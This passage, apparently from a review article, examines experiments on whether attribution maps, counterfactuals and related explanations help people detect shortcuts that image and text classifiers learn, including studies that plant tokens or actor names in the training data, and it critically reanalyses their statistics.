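The shortcut-trained CNN followed the symbols almost perfectly, even when they were wrong. It did as well as the normal CNN on X-rays without symbols, so an ordinary test on such images would not have exposed the shortcut.

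For the maps, Palepu and Beam combined integrated gradients with SmoothGrad. They compared pairs of maps $M$ and $N$ by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(M, N) = \frac{\sum_i M_i N_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i M_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i N_i^2}},$$

which is 1 if the maps differ only in overall strength and 0 if they have no pattern in common. One comparison was between the normally trained and the shortcut-trained network on the same image. The other was between an X-ray with the symbol and the same X-ray without it.

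Palepu and Beam present the similarities as box plots and give no numbers in the text. They report that the CLIP maps were far more consistent than the CNN maps in both comparisons. In the example they show, the shortcut-trained CNN appeared to use only the symbol when one was present, which is consistent with its AUC of 0.001. The comparison between networks is less informative because there was only one network of each kind, and two normally trained CNNs might also have produced quite different maps. Comparing the same network's maps for an X-ray with and without a symbol avoids this problem.

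The CLIP maps are harder to reconcile with the networks' behaviour. Palepu and Beam infer from the maps' similarity that the two CLIP networks were functionally similar, citing the principle that integrated gradients give identical maps for networks that compute the same function. But networks that compute different functions can also have similar maps, and these two behaved very differently. With the symbols on the wrong patients, one had an AUC of 0.737 and the other 0.165.

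The shortcut-trained CLIP became more robust after further training on a small set of X-rays without symbols. Its AUC with misplaced symbols rose to 0.648, while the CNN's reached only 0.012. However, the maps show the networks before this extra training, when CLIP still relied heavily on the symbols.

The maps may have understated the symbol's influence, or the symbol may have changed each score only slightly, but enough to alter the order of the patients, which is all that the AUC measures. A small contribution in a small area would hardly affect a cosine similarity over the whole image. In either case, an auditor reassured by the consistent maps would have missed the shortcut.

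## Synthetic animals, faces and time series with a known answer

Participants already have ideas about how to recognise a dog or a wolf, so when they miss a shortcut in ordinary photographs, it is hard to tell whether the explanation was poor or they misread it. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022) by inventing two animals.

The animals, called Peeky and Stretchy, are computer-generated figures made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is closer to the middle of the body on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. The position of this pair is a number from 0 to 1, and between 0.48 and 0.52 both animals are equally likely. The software, Two4Two, also lets researchers separately set the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks, its posture and the background colour.

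Sixt and colleagues planted two biases, one in colour and one in block shape. Where the leg positions overlapped, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped the model where the legs did not. Block shape followed the legs. Obvious Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and obvious Stretchies mostly round ones, but in the overlap the shape was random, so it gave the model no information beyond what the legs provided. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

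The researchers tested what the model had learned by changing one attribute at a time and recording the change in the logit, the raw score whose sign determines which of the two animals the model predicts.

| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped (%) | Median change in logit | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7 | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1 | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9 | 0.58 | 0.307 |
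| Background colour | 2.6 | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Posture: bending | 3.6 | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Posture: turning (yaw) | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.001 |

The last column gives the share of the logit's variation that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains. This share is high for colour because more red consistently shifts the model's output towards Stretchy.

These cues are weak compared with the hospital tag, which could change most predictions. The answer key is also debatable in borderline cases. Sixt and colleagues count block shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant because only shape pushes the prediction in a consistent direction. But bending the animal flips almost as many predictions as changing its blocks, so participants had some reason to think posture mattered.

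### Three explanations of one model

The researchers compared three explanations of the same model, none of which was an ordinary attribution map. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap can't show which of the two matters.

The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the logit from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. It contained only images and predictions.

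The second used automatically discovered concepts. A program split the activations of one layer into ten components and kept the five that correlated most with the logit. Participants saw example pictures for each, with the matching regions highlighted. The correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34, so even a perfect reader would have gotten limited information about the logit from these concepts.

The third was a set of counterfactuals, altered pictures that show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The model was an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into a picture. It converts an image $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$ and computes the logit as $f(x) = w^\top z + b$. Adding a multiple of the weights $w$ to the features and inverting the network gives the altered picture:

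$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) + \alpha\, w^\top w.$$

The researchers can therefore choose $\alpha$ to produce any logit. Each row of the display showed one animal changing gradually as the model's confidence in one class or the other increased.

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 university graduates through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person watched three tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, studied one kind of explanation, and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

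| Explanation | People analysed | All five | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image grid | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the grid (p = 0.441). They did significantly better on the legs and colour, and significantly worse on the background, though the researchers had not preregistered these comparisons.

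The comparison probably makes both elaborate methods look better than they are, because it leaves out people whom the explanations may have confused. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers suggested that they had copied text or badly misunderstood the task. Nine of these came from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group.

The questions also made the task easier than an audit because they named the five attributes. Every participant therefore had a short list of attributes to check, unlike the blinded reviewers who judged models with hospital tags and blur. Even so, about 41% of the people given the grid missed the colour bias. In an earlier test, reported in *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021), 30 people studied a larger grid of 150 pictures, and 43% identified a colour bias.

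### Seeing a correlation without seeing reliance

More people with the grid identified the block shape (93.0%) than the colour (59.2%), although colour influenced the model more. The grid shows which attributes correlate with the predictions. Because shape was correlated with the legs, a clean model that used only the legs would also have mostly cubic animals in its "very certain" Peeky column. Participants would presumably have called shape relevant for that model too, which would have been a false alarm. The study had no such model, so the grid's high score for shape is weak evidence that people can use the grid to detect what a model relies on.

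Counterfactuals have an advantage here because the picture changes only in ways that follow from the model's own weights. But they also produced a false alarm. The researchers trained a second network to measure each attribute in the altered pictures. On average, the position of the legs changed by 0.662 over the full range of the display, shape by 0.624, colour by 0.440 and background by 0.045. Of the 21 people who reported seeing the small change in the background, 12 concluded that the background mattered and 9 judged the change too slight to count. Those 12 had read the pictures correctly but had no way to tell a meaningful change from a trivial one.

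Some mistakes come more clearly from the participants' own reasoning. Many expected every picture to fit a pattern, so they dismissed colour after seeing a few blue Stretchies. Most who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, while people who thought in terms of likelihood coped better with the exceptions. A shortcut that the model uses only in doubtful cases will always have such exceptions.

The concept group did worse than guessing on all five attributes. Participants often wrote that they expected the program to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One judged the legs irrelevant because the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal. That expectation would explain why many people missed the three relevant attributes, but not why four in five called the background relevant. The paper doesn't fully explain this combination.

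### Faces in frontal pose

Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues presented *Do explanations expose bias?*, a study of face recognition, at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in October 2025. They trained a fair model on a balanced set of synthetic faces and two biased models on sets in which one group, either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces, appeared only from the front. In an online study, 40 participants each compared LRP maps from these models in 32 trials.

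When the alternative was the model with only frontal dark-skinned faces, participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.36). When the alternative was the model with only frontal light-skinned faces, they chose the fair model 41.9% of the time, which is below chance (p = 0.005). Their confidence varied between conditions but was not systematically related to which model was fair.

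The second result may be less certain than it appears from its p-value. The published figures are consistent with a test on about 300 answers per pairing, or seven to eight from each person. A binomial test treats these answers as independent, but answers from the same person are probably correlated. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 would raise the p-value to about 0.03. The evidence that the maps failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they misled people.

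Skin tone and pose are also entangled by design, because each biased model was trained without certain poses for one skin tone. The different results for the two biased models show that it mattered which group lacked the poses, but they don't show why. For example, the light-skinned version may have produced tidier or more face-like maps. The defect is also a gap in the training data, unlike a tag or a snowy background. A map shows where the evidence for one prediction lies, and a missing pose may not show up anywhere in a picture, so readers can't fairly be blamed for failing to find it there.

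### An oracle that gave the answer

If the problem is that real maps contain too little information, people should do well with a map that contains the answer. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with 43 people with some machine learning experience, one of whom they later excluded. They assigned each person to one of seven conditions. In one, people saw no explanation. In the other six, they saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or artificial "oracle" maps, either with the training examples only or with the test questions as well.

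In the first of the study's two tasks, model selection, participants chose between two networks meant to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one on correct labels and the other on data in which all the "bus or train" pictures really showed cars, vans or trucks. This labelling error gives the second network a clear, describable fault, though it is not a planted shortcut. In the second task, participants saw a picture and a copy with a large blurred rectangle, and judged whether the blur would change a sound network's prediction. In both tasks they could study 32 examples.

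Im and colleagues drew the oracle maps by rule, without looking inside the network. For model selection, the rules were:

1. If the network says "bus or train", highlight a vehicle. If there is none, highlight some rectangular region.
2. If the network says there is no bus or train, highlight another object.
3. If both networks give the same answer, highlight the same object for both, but more brightly for the more confident network.

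Someone who has worked out these rules can read each network's answer from the map, check whether the photograph contains a bus, and choose the better network. The oracle for the blurring task was less direct. It highlighted a vehicle or rectangle after a positive prediction and placed highlights at random after a negative one, to hint that blurring a picture without a detected bus would change nothing.

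| Explanation | When shown | Model selection (%) | Effect of blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad | Examples only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| Grad-CAM | Examples only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Oracle | Examples only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| SmoothGrad | Examples and test | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM | Examples and test | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle | Examples and test | 75.6 | 68.1 |

None of the differences from the group without explanations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is only weak evidence that explanations don't help, because each group had only about six people. The published confidence intervals also appear to treat every answer as independent, which would tend to make them too narrow. Even so, the interval for the oracle's 7.8-point gain in model selection runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 21.

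People who could see the oracle during model selection still got about a quarter of the answers wrong, although for questions about individual pictures the correct answer was always in the map. These errors must therefore come from the reader, or from the difficulty of working out an unfamiliar code from 32 examples, rather than from missing information. Nobody had told the participants the rules, and their descriptions show that they interpreted the highlights very differently. For example, one thought that a network was looking for long horizontal smears.

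An oracle map is an upper limit only in that it contains the answer. It doesn't show where the network found its evidence, so a highlighted rectangle could mislead a reader who took it for an ordinary attribution map. A short lesson on the rules might have raised the scores considerably, and the study doesn't rule this out.

In the written descriptions, about 42% of the oracle users mentioned that one network mistook cars and other vehicles for buses, against 17% of people without explanations and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. These percentages represent a handful of people, but they suggest that someone can notice a fault and still fail to apply that knowledge to individual pictures. For detecting a shortcut, noticing the fault would matter more than applying the knowledge.

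Explanations could also distract people from a simple pattern. In the blurring task, 83% of people without explanations noticed that blur did not change negative predictions, compared with 33% of oracle users and 12.5% of people with real maps. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had maps for every picture concentrated on reading each one and so paid less attention to patterns across pictures. SmoothGrad's model-selection scores fit this idea, at 80.0% with maps only on the examples and 48.9% with maps throughout. But the groups were small, so part of that difference could be due to who was in them.

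### Heatmaps shifted away from the evidence

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) varied the quality of an explanation in steps, whereas the oracle was either present or absent. Its 200 participants saw curves with heatmaps and had to predict how an AI would classify each curve. There was no AI; the researchers generated both the curves and the classifications, so they knew exactly which part of each curve was decisive.

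Each curve had 200 time points and was the sum of two parts,

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{n} + \mathbf{f},$$

where $\mathbf{n}$ is a random walk and $\mathbf{f}$ is zero except in a window of 30 points. In that window it forms a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The random walk has peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the one that counted. The heatmap did not reveal the class by itself. Participants had to look at the curve under the highlighted part and discover that a peak meant A.

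Baer and colleagues lowered the heatmaps' correctness by shifting the highlighted window left or right until it overlapped the true one by 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. All of them, including the fully correct ones, contained some noise, so "100%" refers only to the position of the window. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the classification of 20 more without it.

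| Overlap with the decisive part | People | Average correct predictions (%) | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0 | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5 | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4 | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers found no further decline between 70% and 55% and could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which an explanation stops being useful.

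The flat stretch at the bottom is weak evidence for a threshold. At 70% overlap people already averaged 54.4%, only 4.4 points above chance, so their scores had little room to fall further. The two earlier drops, 6.6 and 8.1 points, were about the same size, and a steady decline that levelled off near chance would look much like these results.

The individual scores support the threshold better. At 70% and 55%, nobody scored above 75%, whereas at 100% the scores formed two clusters, one high and one near chance. A shifted window may also make a peak or a valley look like a rise or a fall, so someone could describe the highlighted part accurately and still learn the wrong rule.

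With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the test curves correctly. Given the overall average, the other 28 can't have averaged more than 60%, and if the 23 averaged 90%, the rest averaged about 52%. Many people therefore seem to have learned almost nothing from a correct heatmap. Six participants described only the heatmap, not the curve beneath it, when asked what pattern the AI used.

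Baer and colleagues can't say why the others failed. The task was demanding because the random walk could partly hide a peak, and careless answers are hard to rule out in an online study. But the successful participants saw the same kind of curves with the same quality of explanation. The gap between the clusters is the clearest evidence in these experiments that people can fail to use a correct explanation. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it doesn't show how much correct heatmaps helped the people who succeeded.

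Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% overlap, 40% still agreed, and with 55% overlap, 37% did, although most were close to guessing. As in the face study, an auditor's confidence would not reliably indicate whether the maps had informed her.

### Sixty-eight studies of people using maps

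*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications. In these studies, attribution maps sometimes improved performance but often had no effect or even harmed it. They helped more often when people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its answers or detecting its biases, than when people had to classify images with its help.

For tasks that focus on the AI, the benefits were usually limited to cases where its prediction was wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut is mostly right on ordinary test images, so maps would be least likely to help an auditor find the shortcut when the predictions also show no sign of it.

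Müller found that the choice and quality of the attribution method had surprisingly little influence on the results. The time-series experiment doesn't contradict this, because it varied correctness over a wide range, and real methods may differ by less or in ways that readers don't notice. In the experiment with 1,150 participants, however, Grad-CAM had a substantial advantage on huskies and wolves, so the method can matter a lot in particular tasks even if its average influence is small.

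The review covers only part of this evidence. It excluded simulated explanations and time series, so it left out the oracle maps and the shifted heatmaps. It also required a comparison that included ordinary attribution maps, which Two4Two did not have. Because it set no minimum sample size, some of its null results may come from studies like that of Im and colleagues, where the effect of a useful map could easily have failed to reach significance. Its mixed results are a reason for caution about any general claim that maps help people, but they can't establish that maps usually don't help.

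### Whether the model should use the cue

A reader who perfectly understands a faithful map knows what the model uses, but she still has to decide whether the model should use it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no improvement in the map can settle that question. They discuss scientific research, where people use explanations of a model to learn about the world, but the argument applies equally to shortcuts.

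Let $f$ be the real relationship between a patient's X-ray and a disease, $h$ the model, and $g = E(h)$ the explanation that method $E$ produces from the model. An accuracy test compares the outputs of $h$ with those of $f$, and a faithfulness test compares $g$ with $h$. Neither test checks whether the way $h$ reaches its answers matches the way the disease produces its signs.

Oh and Jin's first example comes from networks that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The maps highlighted both lung tissue and the letters that mark the left or right side of the image. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, which showed that the letters influenced the model. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps were faithful, but they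 marked the letters in the same way as the lungs, so a reader could recognise the shortcut only by knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

Testing at new hospitals would not expose every shortcut. In the second example, patients with the disease are always positioned differently for the X-ray, in every population available for testing. A model that uses the position therefore makes the same predictions as one that uses the disease, and no accuracy test can tell them apart. To distinguish them, researchers would have to edit an image to show a sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones, or find a ward that positions everyone alike.

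A faithful explanation could reveal a difference between the two models that accuracy tests miss, because the models use different features. The reader would still need to know that positioning is not a sign of disease, and the explanation would need to distinguish the two. A heatmap over the chest might not separate the position of the body from the condition of the lungs, for the same reason that it can't separate the colour of a Stretchy from the shape of its blocks.

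Oh and Jin add a third case, in which a model uses no spurious feature and gives the right answer for every possible input, but could still compute its answers differently from the real mechanism. This matters to a scientist who wants to learn about the disease. It matters less to an auditor, who worries that the model will fail when a correlation breaks, because this model is assumed never to fail.

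How much the argument limits attribution maps in practice depends on the cue. Almost anyone knows that a hospital tag is not part of a child's hand, so a faithful map would be enough for them to spot the shortcut. Fewer people know whether a model should use the size of the optic disc in an eye photograph or the background of a traffic sign, and experts may disagree. People may also recognise a bias and accept it. In pilot studies for Two4Two, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. This is one reason the researchers asked participants what the model used rather than whether they would approve it.

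## Planted words in text classifiers

For text, an attribution map scores each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A reader can name a highlighted token, which isn't always possible with a highlighted patch of an image.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial words to find out which attribution methods rank them highest. Their protocol has five main steps:

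1. Choose special tokens that never occur in a real dataset.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the tokens at random places, and let the shortcut determine the label. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Rank the tokens of those texts with each attribution method, and check whether the planted tokens come first.

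The shortcut models labelled at least 99.7% of the new texts correctly. The clean models scored 50%, the same as guessing, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. On ordinary texts, the shortcut models were on average at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the clean ones.

The researchers used three kinds of shortcut. In these invented examples, the planted tokens are "zeroa", "onea" and "ctx".

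| Shortcut | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "The plot zeroa kept me guessing" | Negative, because "zeroa" is present |
| Token in context | "The zeroa cast shines throughout ctx" | Negative, because "zeroa" and "ctx" are both present; "zeroa" alone has no effect |
| Ordered pair | "This zeroa comedy never gets onea old" | Negative, because "zeroa" comes before "onea"; the reverse order means positive |

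The two-token shortcuts imitate a real problem in which sentiment classifiers have learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" in a review, where the "3" means nothing by itself. For these shortcuts, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts and kept the original label, so the model had to learn the combination.

### Precision@k

If a shortcut has $k$ tokens, precision@k is the average share of them among the $k$ highest-ranked tokens of each text:

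$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k},$$

where $D$ is the set of test texts. Suppose a method ranks the tokens of four texts that contain an ordered pair, so $k = 2$. In two texts, both planted tokens take the top two places. In another, "zeroa" comes first but "onea" only ninth, and in the last, neither is in the top two. The precision is $(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625$.

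A second measure, the mean rank, is the average number of tokens one has to read from the top of the list to find every planted token. If that takes 2, 2, 9 and 14 tokens in the four texts, the mean rank is 6.75.

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text token by token. The texts were short film reviews (SST2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Each cell gives the precision first for a single token, then for a token in context, then for an ordered pair.

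| Model and texts | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST2 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 |
| BERT, toxicity | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
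| LSTM, SST2 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 |
| LSTM, toxicity | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

The integrated gradients here use the mask token as the baseline for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text and replaces removed words with the unknown-word token. A random ranking scores 0.10 or less.

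Every method does far better than chance, but how well a method finds one planted token doesn't reliably predict how well it finds two. Gradient times input finds all the single tokens in the LSTM but only 35% of the tokens in context on IMDB.

### Norms, signs and baselines

Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, 768 of them in BERT, so its gradient also has 768 values. The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Another common choice is their mean, in which positive and negative values cancel. A token with gradient values of 3 and −3 has a norm of 4.24 and a mean of 0, while one with 0.5 and 0.5 has a norm of 0.71 and a mean of 0.5, so the two measures rank these tokens in opposite orders. For BERT, switching from the norm to the mean lowers precision from at least 0.87 to at most 0.46.

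The norm is never negative, which is an advantage for BERT, although some researchers have rejected it because it can't show whether a token counts for or against the prediction. On IMDB, gradient times input ranks the single planted token first in 59% of texts, yet the token's mean rank is 106, so its average rank in the other texts must be about 257. A random ranking has a mean rank of 120, which implies that the texts average only about 240 tokens. The missed tokens are therefore at the very bottom, because the method gives them extreme scores with the wrong sign. An auditor who ranked tokens by the absolute value of their scores would probably find most of them.

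The baseline matters just as much for integrated gradients. For BERT and a single planted token on IMDB, precision is 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with a vector of zeros and 0.28 with the token that pads short texts. With the zero baseline, precision matches that of gradient times input in all nine BERT experiments. This is probably because BERT rescales each token's numbers to a standard size early on. Shrinking them towards zero then hardly changes the output, so the gradients along the path point in almost the same direction and produce the same ranking. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 doesn't help.

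LIME's precision depends on what replaces the words it removes. For BERT on SST2 with the token-in-context shortcut, precision falls from 0.88 to 0.62 when LIME uses the mask token instead of the unknown-word token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the mask token doesn't appear in BERT's training for the classification task.

### Why the recommendation covers only BERT

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm to anyone who uses BERT and suspects that a simple combination of words determines the label. They don't extend this recommendation to the LSTM, for which the norm finds only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. They suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let signals bypass layers, but don't test this explanation.

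The LSTM's lowest score is 0.37, for single tokens in toxic comments. But the planted token's mean rank there is 2, so it usually comes just below first place, and a reader who looked at the top few words would see it.

In an article for a wider audience, also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) limit the advice further, to BERT classifiers with a single input. When a model compares two sentences, the shortcut may be something like the number of words they share, which highlighting any single word cannot reveal.

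All the results come from a single training run per model. The study also reports no maps of clean models for texts with the planted tokens, so it gives no false alarm rate. A strange token might have a large gradient even in a model that doesn't rely on it. Even a perfect ranking for the ordered pair shows only which two tokens matter, not that their order determines the label.

### Actor names in film reviews

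Artificial tokens that always determine the label are an extreme case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted real actors' names in film reviews, so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify two-sentence excerpts.

When about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews contained a planted name, the model relied only partly on the names. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the "negative" actor, and its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified almost every review that had the wrong actor in it.

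Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to a later one, and its attention weights determine how much it takes from each. The heads they found copied information from the name to the end of the text, where the model chooses its label, and this information favoured one label. From this they developed Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which works in three steps:

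1. Measure how much each head's output at the last token favours one label over the other, and keep the heads with a large effect.
2. For each of these heads, multiply its attention to a token by how strongly the information it copies from there favours a label.
3. Add up the results over the heads.

As a formula, the score of token $i$ is

$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h) \in \mathcal{H}} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\; \big(x_i^{\,l-1} W^{l,h}_{VO}\big) \cdot (w_A - w_B).$$

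Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of selected heads, $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention from the last token $T$ to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $x_i^{\,l-1}$ is the model's internal vector for token $i$ before that layer. The matrix $W^{l,h}_{VO}$ transforms the vector as the head copies it, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the output vectors of the two labels. If a head puts 60% of its attention on a name, and the copied vector scores 2 points higher for "negative" than for the other label, that head adds 1.2 points to the name's score.

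To test the method, Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews for each test set and inserted either the "negative" actor or a random name. They compared the scores of the planted and random names using two measures. The AUC is how often a planted name outscored a random one. Cohen's d is the difference between the two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. A large d makes it easier to choose a threshold that separates the two groups.

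HTA and LIME were about equally good by AUC, and both were better than integrated gradients. HTA was better than LIME by Cohen's d. The paper plots these results but doesn't state the numbers in the text. HTA also takes much less compute, since it runs the model once per text, whereas LIME runs it at least 1,000 times.

Unlike precision@k, this test includes a kind of false-alarm check, because it compares names that matter with names that don't. But it doesn't measure whether the planted name outranks the other words in the review. It also leaves out the gradient norm, the best method for BERT, so HTA's advantage over LIME and integrated gradients doesn't show that HTA is the best choice for GPT-2. Because Eshuijs and colleagues developed HTA by studying these same planted names, it may work less well on other shortcuts.

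The evidence that the selected heads carry the shortcut is stronger. Naming the wrong actor lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, but by only 6 when these heads were switched off. Switching them off changed accuracy on reviews with the original names by less than 1 point.

HTA scores can be misleading because the internal vector for a token also contains information from the words before it. In a review with the rating "4/10", HTA gives the highest score to "10", the token that completes the rating. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the method might highlight a full stop only because the model has gathered the meaning of the sentence there.

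### How people read highlighted words

Precision@k, AUC and Cohen's d measure rankings and scores, not whether people noticed the planted words, and neither study showed its maps to participants. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) studied an earlier step, whether people correctly understand how important a highlighted word is meant to be.

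Fifty crowd workers each saw 150 sentences from online reviews, with every word shaded in red. They rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random and differed between participants, so no word was systematically darker than another. If participants gave longer words higher ratings, for example, the length itself must have influenced them.

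The researchers repeated the study in German with 25 people and a fact-checking task, and in English with 60 people and real integrated gradients scores. Several factors besides the shade influenced the ratings.

| Factor | Effect in the first study | German study | Integrated gradients study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Ratings rose up to about eight letters, then fell | Significant | Significant |
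| Sentence length | Lower ratings in longer sentences | Significant | Not significant |
| Time | Ratings rose over the course of the experiment | Significant | Not significant |
| Shade compared with the other words | Lower ratings if other words were darker | Not significant | Significant |
| Sentiment of the word | Higher ratings for strongly positive or negative words | Not tested | Not significant |

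The distortions were small. The statistical model puts ratings on a continuous scale where about two units equal one rating point. In the first study, the shade moved ratings by more than ten units, or about five points, while each of the other factors moved them by roughly one unit at most, or half a point. An effect of half a point is too small to hide a dark red planted word among pale ones, but it could change which of two similarly shaded words seems more important.

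Bar charts above the words removed the effect of word length, probably because the bars were all the same width. Adjusting the shades to compensate for the predicted errors removed the effect of time but not the effect of word length.

The participants' comments suggest a more serious problem, which is that people may dismiss a highlighted shortcut because it makes no sense to them. One participant gave a full stop a rating of only 3, despite its red shading, because they couldn't see why it would matter. This is only an anecdote, and the researchers had pointed every participant to the word in question, whereas an auditor would have to notice it unaided.

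### Cues proposed by a language model

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for unknown shortcuts in text classifiers without using attribution maps. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels, 40 at a time, and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. After removing duplicates and repairing faulty programs, UNMASK keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

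A correlation in the data doesn't prove that the classifier uses the pattern, so UNMASK also tests the classifier. It first checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. GPT-4o then makes a small edit that removes the pattern without changing the correct label. The program verifies that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. For each original text $x$ and edited text $x'$, the effect is

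$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the label associated with the pattern. UNMASK counts a pattern as a shortcut if its removal lowers this probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

The main test used natural language inference, in which a classifier judges whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). UNMASK confirmed nine of its ten final patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar but more thoroughly trained model. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

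| Pattern | Associated label | Average drop (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 15.0 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Second sentence more than 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 11.1 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 7.9 | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "And" or "but" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 6.7 | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
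| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Of the ten patterns, the one in the last row correlates most strongly with its label. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that even a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that the model uses the pattern. This is true in general, but this example is weak support for it. The drop is about as large as the one for negation, and the test had only 27 pairs of texts, compared with 421 for negation, so BERT may well use the pattern.

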